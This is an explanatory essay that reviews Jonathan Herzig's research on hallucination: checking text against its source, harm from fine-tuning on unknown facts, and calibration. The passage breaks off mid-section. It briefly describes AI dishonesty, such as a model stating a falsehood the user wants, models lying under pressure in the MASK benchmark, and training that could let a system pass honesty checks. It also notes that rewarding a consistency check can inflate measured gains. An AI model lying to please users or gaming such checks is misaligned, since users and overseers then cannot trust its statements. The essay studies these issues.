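# What Jonathan Herzig's research implies for building reliable, truthful language models

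## Truth, consistency with a source, and honesty

Jonathan Herzig is a research scientist at Google Research who works on natural language processing. His doctoral thesis at Tel Aviv University, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2021), was on translating sentences into formal queries that a computer can run. Since 2022 he has co-written a series of papers on hallucinations, which are fluent statements from a large language model that are false or unsupported by the document it was given.

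Five papers form the core of this work. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic methods for checking a text against its source, and *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) introduced a newly trained checker. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on new facts affected the facts it already had. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for knowledge that a model holds but does not express. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why generating reasoning first helps a model recall simple facts. Herzig is last author of the 2024 and 2026 papers, a position that in this field often goes to a senior researcher on the project. He is third of ten authors on *TRUE*, second of five on *TrueTeacher* and seventh of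 eight on *Inside-Out*. Zorik Gekhman is first author of every paper except *TRUE*. Roee Aharoni of Google is an author of four of the five, and Idan Szpektor of Google and Roi Reichart of the Technion are authors of three each.

Herzig appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, outside these papers and a Google Research blog post. In that post, *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest that rewarding factually supported reasoning steps during training might make models more reliable. Their suggestion is about engineering, so any implications for debates about honest AI have to be drawn from the experiments.

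### How a model comes by its facts

A language model gets most of its facts from pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the corpus well. The weights come to link Paris with France because that link makes text about Paris easier to predict. How often a fact appears in the corpus matters a good deal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, while another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The facts stored in the weights are called the model's parametric knowledge.

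After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good responses, so that it follows instructions rather than merely continuing text. People or other models write those responses, which may contain facts the model never learned in pre-training. Developers also train on human preferences at this stage, but in Herzig's studies fine-tuning means supervised training on questions with set answers.

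A model can also get facts from text in its prompt, such as an article a user pastes in or results a search tool adds. It can use that text to answer without any change to its weights.

Closed-book question answering tests only parametric knowledge, because the model gets a question without documents or a search engine. Herzig's three later studies all take questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions and answers made from entries in the Wikidata database. Each entry links a subject, a relation and an object, so the entry placing Paris in France becomes "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Gekhman and Herzig give a harder example, the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A model cannot work out that year by arithmetic or deduction if its weights do not hold it.

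A single closed-book answer is weak evidence of which facts a model's weights encode. The model may have guessed correctly, which is why the 2025 study used only relations such as a person's spouse or a book's author, where guessing rarely works. If the answer is wrong, the model may lack the fact or may have failed to retrieve it on that attempt.

### Consistency, truth and honesty

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town bridge opened in 1932, but it actually opened in 1934. If a model summarises the article and repeats the 1932 date, the summary is false but factually consistent, because all its factual content agrees with the source. If the summary also includes the correct claim that the same engineer built the town's railway station, it becomes inconsistent, because the article never mentions the station.

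Honovich and colleagues chose the second verdict deliberately. Some earlier researchers had separated unsupported statements that are wrong from unsupported statements that are right. TRUE considers only the information in the source, so it treats both as inconsistent. Its data include plain contradictions and claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. In one contradiction, a summary gives the activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, while the article gives it as 92. The definition excludes opinions and small talk.

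Honovich and colleagues set aside truth about the world because they consider judging a fact against the "real world" subjective, dependent on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs (they cite Heidegger). They argue that comparison with a given text is a better-defined task. The claim of subjectivity is overstated, since the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on anyone's values, and the later closed-book studies grade answers against set facts without much difficulty. But comparing two texts does have practical advantages. The checker needs no outside source of facts, and people who disagree about a label can point to a line in the source. The terminology can mislead, however, because the paper uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, so a summary it calls "factual" can be entirely false.

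Without the article, a model asked when the bridge opened might give the false answer 1932. This is a sincere error if the model gives that year because its weights encode it, but a lie if they encode 1934 and the model says 1932 because the user clearly wants to hear it.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines terms that separate these cases. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ true(S). It is honest if states(S) ⇒ believes(S), and undeluded if believes(S) ⇒ true(S). A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. A system with no beliefs that never states anything meets all three conditions, so a useful test must also reward answering. In practice, Evans and colleagues relax the standard for truthfulness because no system that makes many statements avoids every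 error, but they think complete honesty may be achievable.

| Case | Agrees with the article? | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary repeats the article's wrong year | Yes | No | Depends on what the model believes, and on whether it presents the year as the article's |
| Summary adds the railway station | No | Yes | Yes, if the model believes it |
| Sincere error, no article given | No article to compare | No | Yes |
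| Lie, no article given | No article to compare | No | No |

A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish between the last two rows. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which adopts the definitions of Evans and colleagues, divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty, and observes that current truthfulness tests mostly do not separate them. Better knowledge would fix a sincere error but not a lie, because the lying model already has the knowledge.

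Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommend truthfulness as the standard to enforce, because an outsider can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also warn that if training rewards a false statement and penalises saying what the system does not believe, the system could satisfy both pressures by acquiring the false belief, and would then pass an honesty check. Since nobody can demand perfect truth, they propose penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

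Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They also ask for the same fact in a setting that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement, and count a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60), so a gain in one need not bring a gain in the other. The correlations do not show that scale makes models dishonest, and Ren and colleagues point to design decisions and fine-tuning.

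The method infers a model's beliefs from its answers under neutral conditions, so it cannot detect information that the model encodes internally but that never appears in its answers. This limitation is directly relevant to Herzig's later work.

### Calibration

None of these verdicts depends on how confident the model was. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. If only 50 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 90 are correct, it is underconfident. The confidence may be a figure in the model's output or one that researchers measure, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to words or from how often repeated samples agree. When confidence lies between 0% and 100%, calibration applies only to a collection of answers.

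Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast chance of rain equals the share of days on which it rains. A stricter requirement applies this to each level of confidence, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. A forecaster can meet even the stricter requirement without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

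A calibrated model can therefore still make many errors, and the one in the example above gets about 30 of its 100 answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pre-trained model must make errors on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. Let *sr* be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and let *δ* measure miscalibration by comparing how much of the model's output and how much real text lies above a certain probability threshold. The model's error rate is then at least *sr* − *δ*, less some terms that shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but its output then no longer matches the text it trained on, so *δ*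 is large.

Evans and colleagues count good calibration and openness about the limits of one's knowledge as part of "broad" truthfulness. The narrow standard they want to enforce covers only false statements.

### What counts as a hallucination

In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that "hallucination" has no settled definition in their field. They follow an earlier survey in distinguishing faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the context the model received, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world. Herzig's papers cover both kinds, and the closed-book studies also differ from one another.

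In TRUE, "hallucination" means content that the source does not support. For one of its datasets, people judged whether summaries contained hallucinations, and Honovich and colleagues converted those judgments directly into consistency labels.

In the 2026 recall study, Gekhman and colleagues instead count a wrong answer to a closed-book question. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three language models they studied, compare each answer with the reference answer. They also apply the word to false statements in the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its final answer, and checked those statements using the same model connected to a search engine.

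The fine-tuning study uses the narrowest sense, in which a hallucination is a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could answer after pre-training. In their main experiments, Gekhman and colleagues measured this indirectly, by comparing test accuracy between models fine-tuned on different data. They kept the people and places in the training questions out of the test. They argue that a question whose answer the model never knew stays unanswerable whichever training set it receives, so a fall in accuracy must come from questions whose answers it did know. The study treats these lost answers as hallucinations whether the fact has vanished from the weights or remains there while the model produces something else, and its measure cannot distinguish the two.

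The definitions classify the bridge examples differently. By TRUE's definition, the summary with the wrong year contains no hallucination, but the true sentence about the railway station is one. If a model never learned when the bridge opened and guesses 1932, the guess is a hallucination by the recall study's definition but not by the fine-tuning study's.

Newer papers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, including answers that contradict the user's prompt and answers that contradict the training data or the outside world. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word only for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification. Under their definition, a model that wrongly answers "possibly 1932, but I am unsure" has made a mistake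 but has not hallucinated, provided the stated doubt reflects real uncertainty in the model. All three have co-authored papers with Herzig, Gal Yona on the fine-tuning study, Mor Geva on the recall study and Yossi Matias on TRUE. Their definition ties hallucination more closely to calibration and honesty than any of those papers did. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different studies cannot be compared as if they measured the same fault.

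Herzig's papers bear on three claims, which rest on different concepts from this list:

- Automatic checks can scale: software can judge whether a text agrees with its source reliably enough, and cheaply enough, to replace much human checking. This is a claim about consistency, and it holds or fails whether or not the sources are true.
- Training on unknown facts causes some hallucination: fine-tuning a model on answers it does not already know leads it to get wrong some answers that it did know.
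- Models know more than they say: a model's internal states can favour the right answer when its output does not. To test this, researchers first have to decide what it means for a model to know something, and to call the resulting silence dishonest they would need an account of belief as well.

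## Automatic checks of text against its source

Annotators for *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) spent about four minutes checking each difficult example against its source by hand. At that pace, checking a million texts would take one full-time worker more than thirty years. Software is far faster, so whether checks can scale depends on how often it is right and which mistakes it makes.

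### How TRUE tests a checker

Researchers used to build a checker for one task, such as summarisation, and test it only on that task. For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues gathered 11 datasets in which people had already judged whether a text was consistent with its source. The datasets cover news summarisation, conversation about a supplied passage, verification of claims against evidence, and paraphrasing.

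The original labels followed different schemes, so TRUE converts them all to yes or no. In one summarisation dataset, where raters scored consistency from 1 to 5, TRUE counts a summary as consistent only if all three expert raters gave it a 5. The conversion makes the datasets comparable but discards how serious the errors are, so a summary with one wrong age gets the same label as one that is entirely made up.

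Earlier evaluations mostly measured whether a metric ranked text-generating systems in the same order as human judges did. A metric can do that well and still misjudge many individual texts, because its errors partly cancel out across a system's output. TRUE therefore evaluates 12 metrics example by example, using ROC AUC, the chance that a random consistent text gets a higher score than a random inconsistent one. The paper reports this figure multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. ROC AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "consistent" and "inconsistent", but anyone who deploys a checker still has to choose one.

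### Inference and question answering

In the source text of one of TRUE's paraphrasing examples, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums on them. The paraphrase makes Beinhorn the producer and Lee the drummer. Almost every word matches, so a metric that counts shared words is of little use. Word overlap scores 51.1 on the dataset this pair comes from.

A natural language inference (NLI) checker treats the source as a premise and the new text as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Honovich and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, on ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult inference problems. The checker should return a low probability for the Beinhorn pair, since nothing in the source identifies Beinhorn as the producer.

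A question-based checker such as Q² picks a phrase from the new text, for example "Michael Beinhorn", and generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "Who produced the tracks?" A second model answers the question from the source alone and gets "Tommy Lee". Q² then compares the two answers, in this case with an NLI model, and averages the results over all its questions.

The NLI checker averaged 81.5 and Q² 80.7. SummaC, which applies NLI to pairs of single sentences, averaged 81.4. No other single method in the main comparison scored above 72.2. These averages leave out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data. Averaging the three methods' scores for each text raised the result to 86.0. In 85% of the cases where this corrected at least one checker's mistake, the other two had been right, so the combination worked much like a majority vote.

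All three lost accuracy on sources longer than about 200 words, although the NLI checker and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 words. In dialogue, a reply that began "I've never heard of stamps" before correctly defining philately could count as inconsistent because the source didn't mention the speaker's experience. Such remarks explained 10 of the 62 misjudged dialogue responses the team examined. The checkers also missed small errors in mostly accurate texts. When only one detail is wrong, most of Q²'s questions get matching answers, so its average score stays high.

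Of the 80 examples that all three checkers appeared to get wrong, 35 had an incorrect human label. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 labels were incorrect. That error rate is low enough to trust the ranking of good and bad methods, but too high to read much into a gap of a point or two.

### A large model as teacher

NLI datasets mostly contain short sentence pairs, whereas a summary condenses a whole article. Researchers had tried to fill this gap by automatically inserting errors into human-written summaries, with uneven results. One method changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water" in a summary about a fire engine and labelled the result inconsistent, although the article described a waterlogged sinkhole.

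In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used the errors that summarisation models make by themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune five T5 models, from the smallest to the 11-billion-parameter version, to write one-sentence news summaries.
2. Have each model summarise the same large collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles.
3. Prompt a much larger model, FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, to label every summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article.
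4. Train a T5-11B "student" on those labels together with ANLI.

Using models of different sizes in the first step produces a range of errors. The teacher labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The process produced about 1.4 million labelled examples without using any human-written summaries of the articles.

The student averaged 87.8 on TRUE's five summarisation datasets. The same T5 model trained on ANLI alone had scored 82.7, the best earlier single checker had scored 83.0, and TRUE's combination of three checkers had scored 84.8. The student also beat its teacher, which scored 84.9 with about fifty times as many parameters. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that focused training on one task, with the right kind of text, made up for the difference in size.

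The researchers then tested whether the advantage held on other material. Each method supplied 100,000 training examples built from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the test used BBC-style one-sentence summaries from another dataset, XSum. Adding TrueTeacher's data to ANLI raised the score from 85.0 to 86.0, while adding data from four rival methods lowered it to between 74.0 and 82.0. One rival, Falsesum, had matched TrueTeacher on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. However, the test somewhat favoured TrueTeacher, because its summarisers had learned their style from XSum.

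The team also generated examples in English, French, Spanish and German and tested on 45 languages. Scores improved in 35 of them, and the average over all test examples rose from 71.6 to 75.3. The test set had 3,150 examples, about 70 per language, so the average is more informative than the result for any one language.

The student could inherit its teacher's mistakes. Experts who reviewed 100 of the labels agreed with 89. Random errors at about this rate seem to do little harm. When Gekhman and colleagues flipped some labels at random to match the lower accuracy of an older method, the student's score fell by only about one point. Filtering out doubtful labels made the data more accurate but did not improve the student.

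The teacher erred mostly by labelling inconsistent summaries as consistent, though. The experts disputed ten of 50 "consistent" labels but only one of 50 "inconsistent" labels. Adding more data labelled by the same teacher does not remove this bias. The student outperformed the teacher on human-labelled tests, which shows that it did more than imitate the teacher, but nobody in the study checked whether the student was also too lenient.

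### Why a good checker can filter badly

Suppose a developer runs a checker on 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are inconsistent with their sources. The checker catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 consistent ones. A checker with a ROC AUC of about 88, like the student model in TrueTeacher, could plausibly have these error rates.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
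| Consistent | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31%, are correct. In general, if a share *p* of texts is inconsistent, and the checker flags a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of correct flags is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If half the texts were inconsistent, 80% of the same checker's flags would be correct. ROC AUC is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

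Whether it is acceptable for only 31% of flags to be correct depends on the use. It may be fine for cleaning training data, where removing the flagged summaries cuts the share of bad ones from 10% to under 3% but also discards a fifth of the good ones. A human reviewer who finds that two in three flags are false alarms will soon stop reading them.

Hallucination rates near 10% are realistic. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard by the company Vectara on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document. Hobbs and Hinson sell a checking system that combines three models, and they tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 human-labelled claims. In the benchmark's largest dataset, only 8% of claims lack support. The system flags 91% of those and passes 85% of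 the supported ones, but because supported claims are so much more common, only about 34% of its flags are right by the paper's counts. One of the three models, used alone, catches fewer unsupported claims (79%) but raises fewer false alarms, and nearly half its flags are right.

### Do the scores carry over to new material?

TRUE's results suggest that one method can do well across tasks. However, in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of metric on four datasets, with 37 language models, and found that most metrics agreed poorly with human judgments and with one another. Q² scored 0.82 on one question-answering set but 0.54 on a dialogue set, where guessing would score 0.50. An NLI classifier trained on dialogue did well on the dialogue benchmark it suited but scored at about chance elsewhere. Two metrics seemed to do well on some data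 only because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were hallucinations.

The study covers dialogue and question answering but not summarisation, and it tests neither TRUE's NLI checker nor TrueTeacher's student model. It is therefore weak evidence against those two models, but strong evidence that a checker validated on one kind of text may not work on another. In TRUE's own tests, the NLI checker's scores also ranged from 72.7 on one dialogue dataset to 93.2 on a fact-verification dataset.

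Artificial test errors also make checkers look more accurate than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detectors using F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. On a benchmark of artificially produced hallucinations, every detector scored above 0.8, and a fine-tuned one reached 0.996. On errors that models had made in ordinary use, none reached 0.7. On one of these benchmarks, the detectors scored a further 0.09 to 0.23 lower when sources exceeded 5,000 characters, so the weakness that TRUE found with long inputs persists.

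### Checking citations and reasoning steps

Herzig and several colleagues applied the NLI checker to citations. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines a task in which a system must answer a question and point to a Wikipedia paragraph that supports the answer. Human raters decide whether the paragraph fully supports it. An automatic measure, AutoAIS, replaces the raters with a T5-11B model, which Herzig and Aharoni helped provide by training the project's NLI models.

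Across systems, AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, compared with 0.45 for matching answers against a reference list. The correlation was much lower for individual answers and varied from system to system, a gap that TRUE exposes by scoring each example separately. System averages could also be misleading. AutoAIS scored the best system within a percentage point of its human rating, but gave 41.9% to a system that needed fewer resources, which people rated at 48.6%.

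Bohnet and colleagues also let the checker choose the supporting paragraph from 50 candidates. Human-rated attribution improved from 65.5% to 71.4% for the best system, though by less than the checker's scores would have predicted. Choosing the highest-scoring paragraph also favors paragraphs that the checker mistakenly scores too high, so the team did not grade these versions with AutoAIS. The same problem would arise if a developer rewarded a model during training for passing a consistency check and then used that check to measure the improvement.

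Reasoning is harder to check than citation, because a step can state a false fact or fail to follow from earlier steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, including Herzig, 2024) gives an example in which a model lists the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from the figures, but the Texas figure is false. The team had people label 3,360 steps from 1,002 model answers, judging factual steps against Wikipedia passages and logical steps against the steps before them.

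The T5 NLI checker scored 88.4 on factual steps (F1 averaged over both labels), ahead of much larger models, including PaLM 2 at 85.9. It came last on logical steps, with 47.3 against PaLM 2's 77.6. Training on whether a passage supports a simple fact evidently did not make it good at judging logical steps. However, more of the answers contained a step without full factual support (77%) than a logical error (19%).

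Unsupported steps are often true, like the sentence about the railway station in the bridge example. Jacovi and colleagues fact-checked 40 of them and found that 21 were true. Usually the passage was relevant but left out some background knowledge, or the search had returned the wrong passage. Bohnet and colleagues defend attribution by arguing that readers can inspect the source and judge its reliability themselves. That is a good reason to show citations, but it leaves readers to judge the sources.

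### Trained checkers and large models as judges

TrueTeacher proposed a small checker because running a 540-billion-parameter model on every text was too expensive to be practical in 2023. Its small student model was also more accurate than the large one, but by 2025 that accuracy advantage had gone. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck, a checker with 7 billion parameters, with 12 general language models on examples from 14 benchmarks. The best general model, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 88.7, while MiniCheck scored 81.2. The gap was small on ordinary claims and widened to about 16 points on one benchmark of complex material such as financial tables. The team also trained their own small model, and adding synthetic examples that combine facts from several documents raised its score from 81.1 to 83.8.

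Faulty labels had hidden part of this difference. Among 1,749 examples, Seo and colleagues found 117 with wrong labels and 159 that were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck dropped from above to below o1 prompted without worked examples. The clean-up may have helped the general models somewhat, because other language models flagged the examples for human review.

In late 2026 specialised models are again close to the best general ones. Hobbs and Hinson report that the top five published systems on LLM-AggreFact are "decision models", which return a probability for a closed question instead of writing text. The best averages 79.45% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught). On a sample of 2,992 claims, a frontier general model scored 79.6% and two commercial decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%.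 The models differed more in the kinds of error they made than in their overall scores. The decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught 67% of unsupported ones, while the general model managed about 80% of each. The decision models therefore suit developers more worried about false alarms, and the general model suits those more worried about missed errors.

Using both kinds can save money. For a fifth of the claims, the two decision models confidently agreed that the claim had support. They were right about 98.7% of these, and the system did not call the expensive model for them. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a panel of ten small open models that came within about three points of a frontier judge at roughly 1/64 of the price.

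Large models used as judges now agree well with people on isolated facts. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, measures this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.88, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.79. The contrast with the scores below 0.7 on naturally occurring hallucinations suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the doubtful fact within a longer answer.

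### Finding the unsupported part

TRUE's yes-or-no labels suited models that made frequent, obvious errors. Better models tend to get one detail wrong in an otherwise accurate text. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary about "a man who died of measles". According to the source article, the man had measles, but an examination had not established the cause of death. A verdict on the sentence, or even on the claim "the man died of measles", doesn't identify the wrong detail. Cattan and colleagues therefore split the claim into smaller question-and-answer pairs. The article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles".

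For 27% of the verbs and event nouns in the data, the source supported some of the details but not others. The finer division also made annotators more careful. They found unsupported details in ten summaries that an earlier project had passed as fully supported, and a review confirmed errors in seven of them.

Automatic checkers can judge these small pairs, and GPT-4o did better than the trained checkers on all three of the study's datasets. The choice of cut-off also matters. On answers from AI search engines, TrueTeacher's student model ranked the pairs fairly well, with a ROC AUC of 80.5, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was badly placed for its scores and gave a balanced accuracy of only 57.8%, close to guessing.

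A flag is easier to act on when it marks the exact words in question. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a system that passes the suspect words to a second model for correction, which reduces unsupported claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) argues that highlighting words is not enough for auditing, and proposes linking each one to the relevant evidence in the source so that a reviewer can check the verdict without rereading the whole document.

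Checking a claim part by part can also catch more errors. On long news articles with summaries of several sentences, Hobbs and Hinson's system, which works this way, caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which judged each summary as a whole, caught 21. But on claims from Wikipedia, the system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the component model, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or treated a trivial missing detail as an error.

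## Training on unknown facts, hallucination and calibration

A consistency checker works on text that a model has already produced. In a 2024 study, Gekhman, Herzig and their colleagues examined an earlier stage, testing one way developers may cause false answers when they fine-tune a model.

### The conjecture

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that the effect of training a model on correct answers depends on what the model already knows. In The Decoder's account of the talk, one training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model saw that fact in pre-training, it learns to report what it knows. Another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model never saw that fact, it learns to produce a name without knowing the answer. Schulman expected the same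 problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because the small model knows less than ChatGPT.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already made a more general version of the argument. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations. A human expert acts confidently on information they have seen. A model that imitates the expert without having that information must guess it, and then acts as if it had seen it. Gao therefore expects a model to be overconfident where its demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident where the demonstrator knows less.

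In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument and concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". That is too strong by Evans and colleagues' definitions, because a model that guesses need not believe anything different from what it states. One reader of the essay pointed to OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination, and asked for experimental evidence. Another doubted that the argument applies when training updates all of a model's weights, because the model might then learn the new fact.

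### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To test the conjecture, researchers need to know which training facts are new to the model. In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues estimated this with a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, before any fine-tuning, using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded one "greedy" answer, produced by choosing the most probable next word-piece at every step, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They then compared the 170 answers to each question with the reference answer.

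| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right for every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? Always "Ernest Holmes" (right) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right for some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? Sometimes "Punta Gorda" (right), sometimes "Belmopan" | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but a random draw sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Greedy answers include "Actor"; a random draw gives "Journalist" (right) | 17% |
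| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? "Louisiana", "Texas" and others, never "Hubbard County" (right) | 36% |

A model can fail to produce a fact in 170 attempts and still hold some trace of it. Herzig's next study examined this possibility. The team considered using invented facts, which no model could have learned, but feared that training on them would have different effects from training on real ones. For example, a made-up birthplace for Barack Obama would contradict something the model had learned, so the experiment would measure how models revise facts rather than how they add new ones.

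### What the 2024 experiments found

Every training set had 6,142 questions covering 12 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. The researchers varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. They trained each model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its performance at "early stopping", the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, which usually came after five to ten epochs.

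The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories combined). At early stopping, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Test accuracy was lower when the training set contained more Unknown facts, and this gap widened with further training, to as much as 14 points.

Because the size of the training set was fixed, more Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones, which could have explained the drop in performance. To test this, the team removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. At early stopping this made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had been roughly harmless up to then. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples did far worse than those trained without them, which had lost very little. This is the study's best causal evidence, since the two sets of models differ only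 in the Unknown examples.

A regression over all the training runs summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ size of training set) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ size of training set)

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half Unknown, it predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4.2 points between the stage where the model has learned only the Known half and the stage where it has learned everything. In the actual run, accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%, although the formula puts both levels more than two points too low.

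Accuracy also fell, by up to 6 points, on kinds of question that were absent from training. The researchers tested seven such relations, having discarded candidates that were too close to the training relations (place of death, for example, resembles place of birth). The regression coefficients for these seven were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0. Training a model on where unfamiliar places are can thus lower its accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general behaviour of answering without grounds, as Schulman had argued.

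In a further experiment each training set came from a single category. Facts that the model knew perfectly were not the best material.

| Training set | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
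| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples worked best, mainly because it helped with other MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy reached 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples. Training on facts the model can only sometimes recall seems to help it recall other facts of that kind. The natural mixture did equally well at early stopping but lost more accuracy with further training.

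A weakness of the study is that Gekhman and colleagues mostly infer hallucination from overall accuracy. The HighlyKnown questions in the last column come close to measuring it directly, because the model had answered them correctly with every prompt. After long training on Unknown facts, it got 44% of these questions wrong.

The study's other limits are more serious. It used one model and short factual answers, and few developers would train for 50 epochs on the same questions. Its two simplest remedies are to stop early or to remove Unknown examples. Early stopping is harder when a developer trains on many tasks with different best stopping points. Removal requires sorting every fact, which took more than 15 million model runs here, and nobody has a ready equivalent of SliCK for essays or long explanations. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team nonetheless applied the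 principle by trying to keep fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training.

### Why would new facts damage old ones?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on other models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, but they explain it differently. Gekhman also worked on the original study. They trained models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 points from its peak in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 11 to 12 points in a larger Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy held steady.

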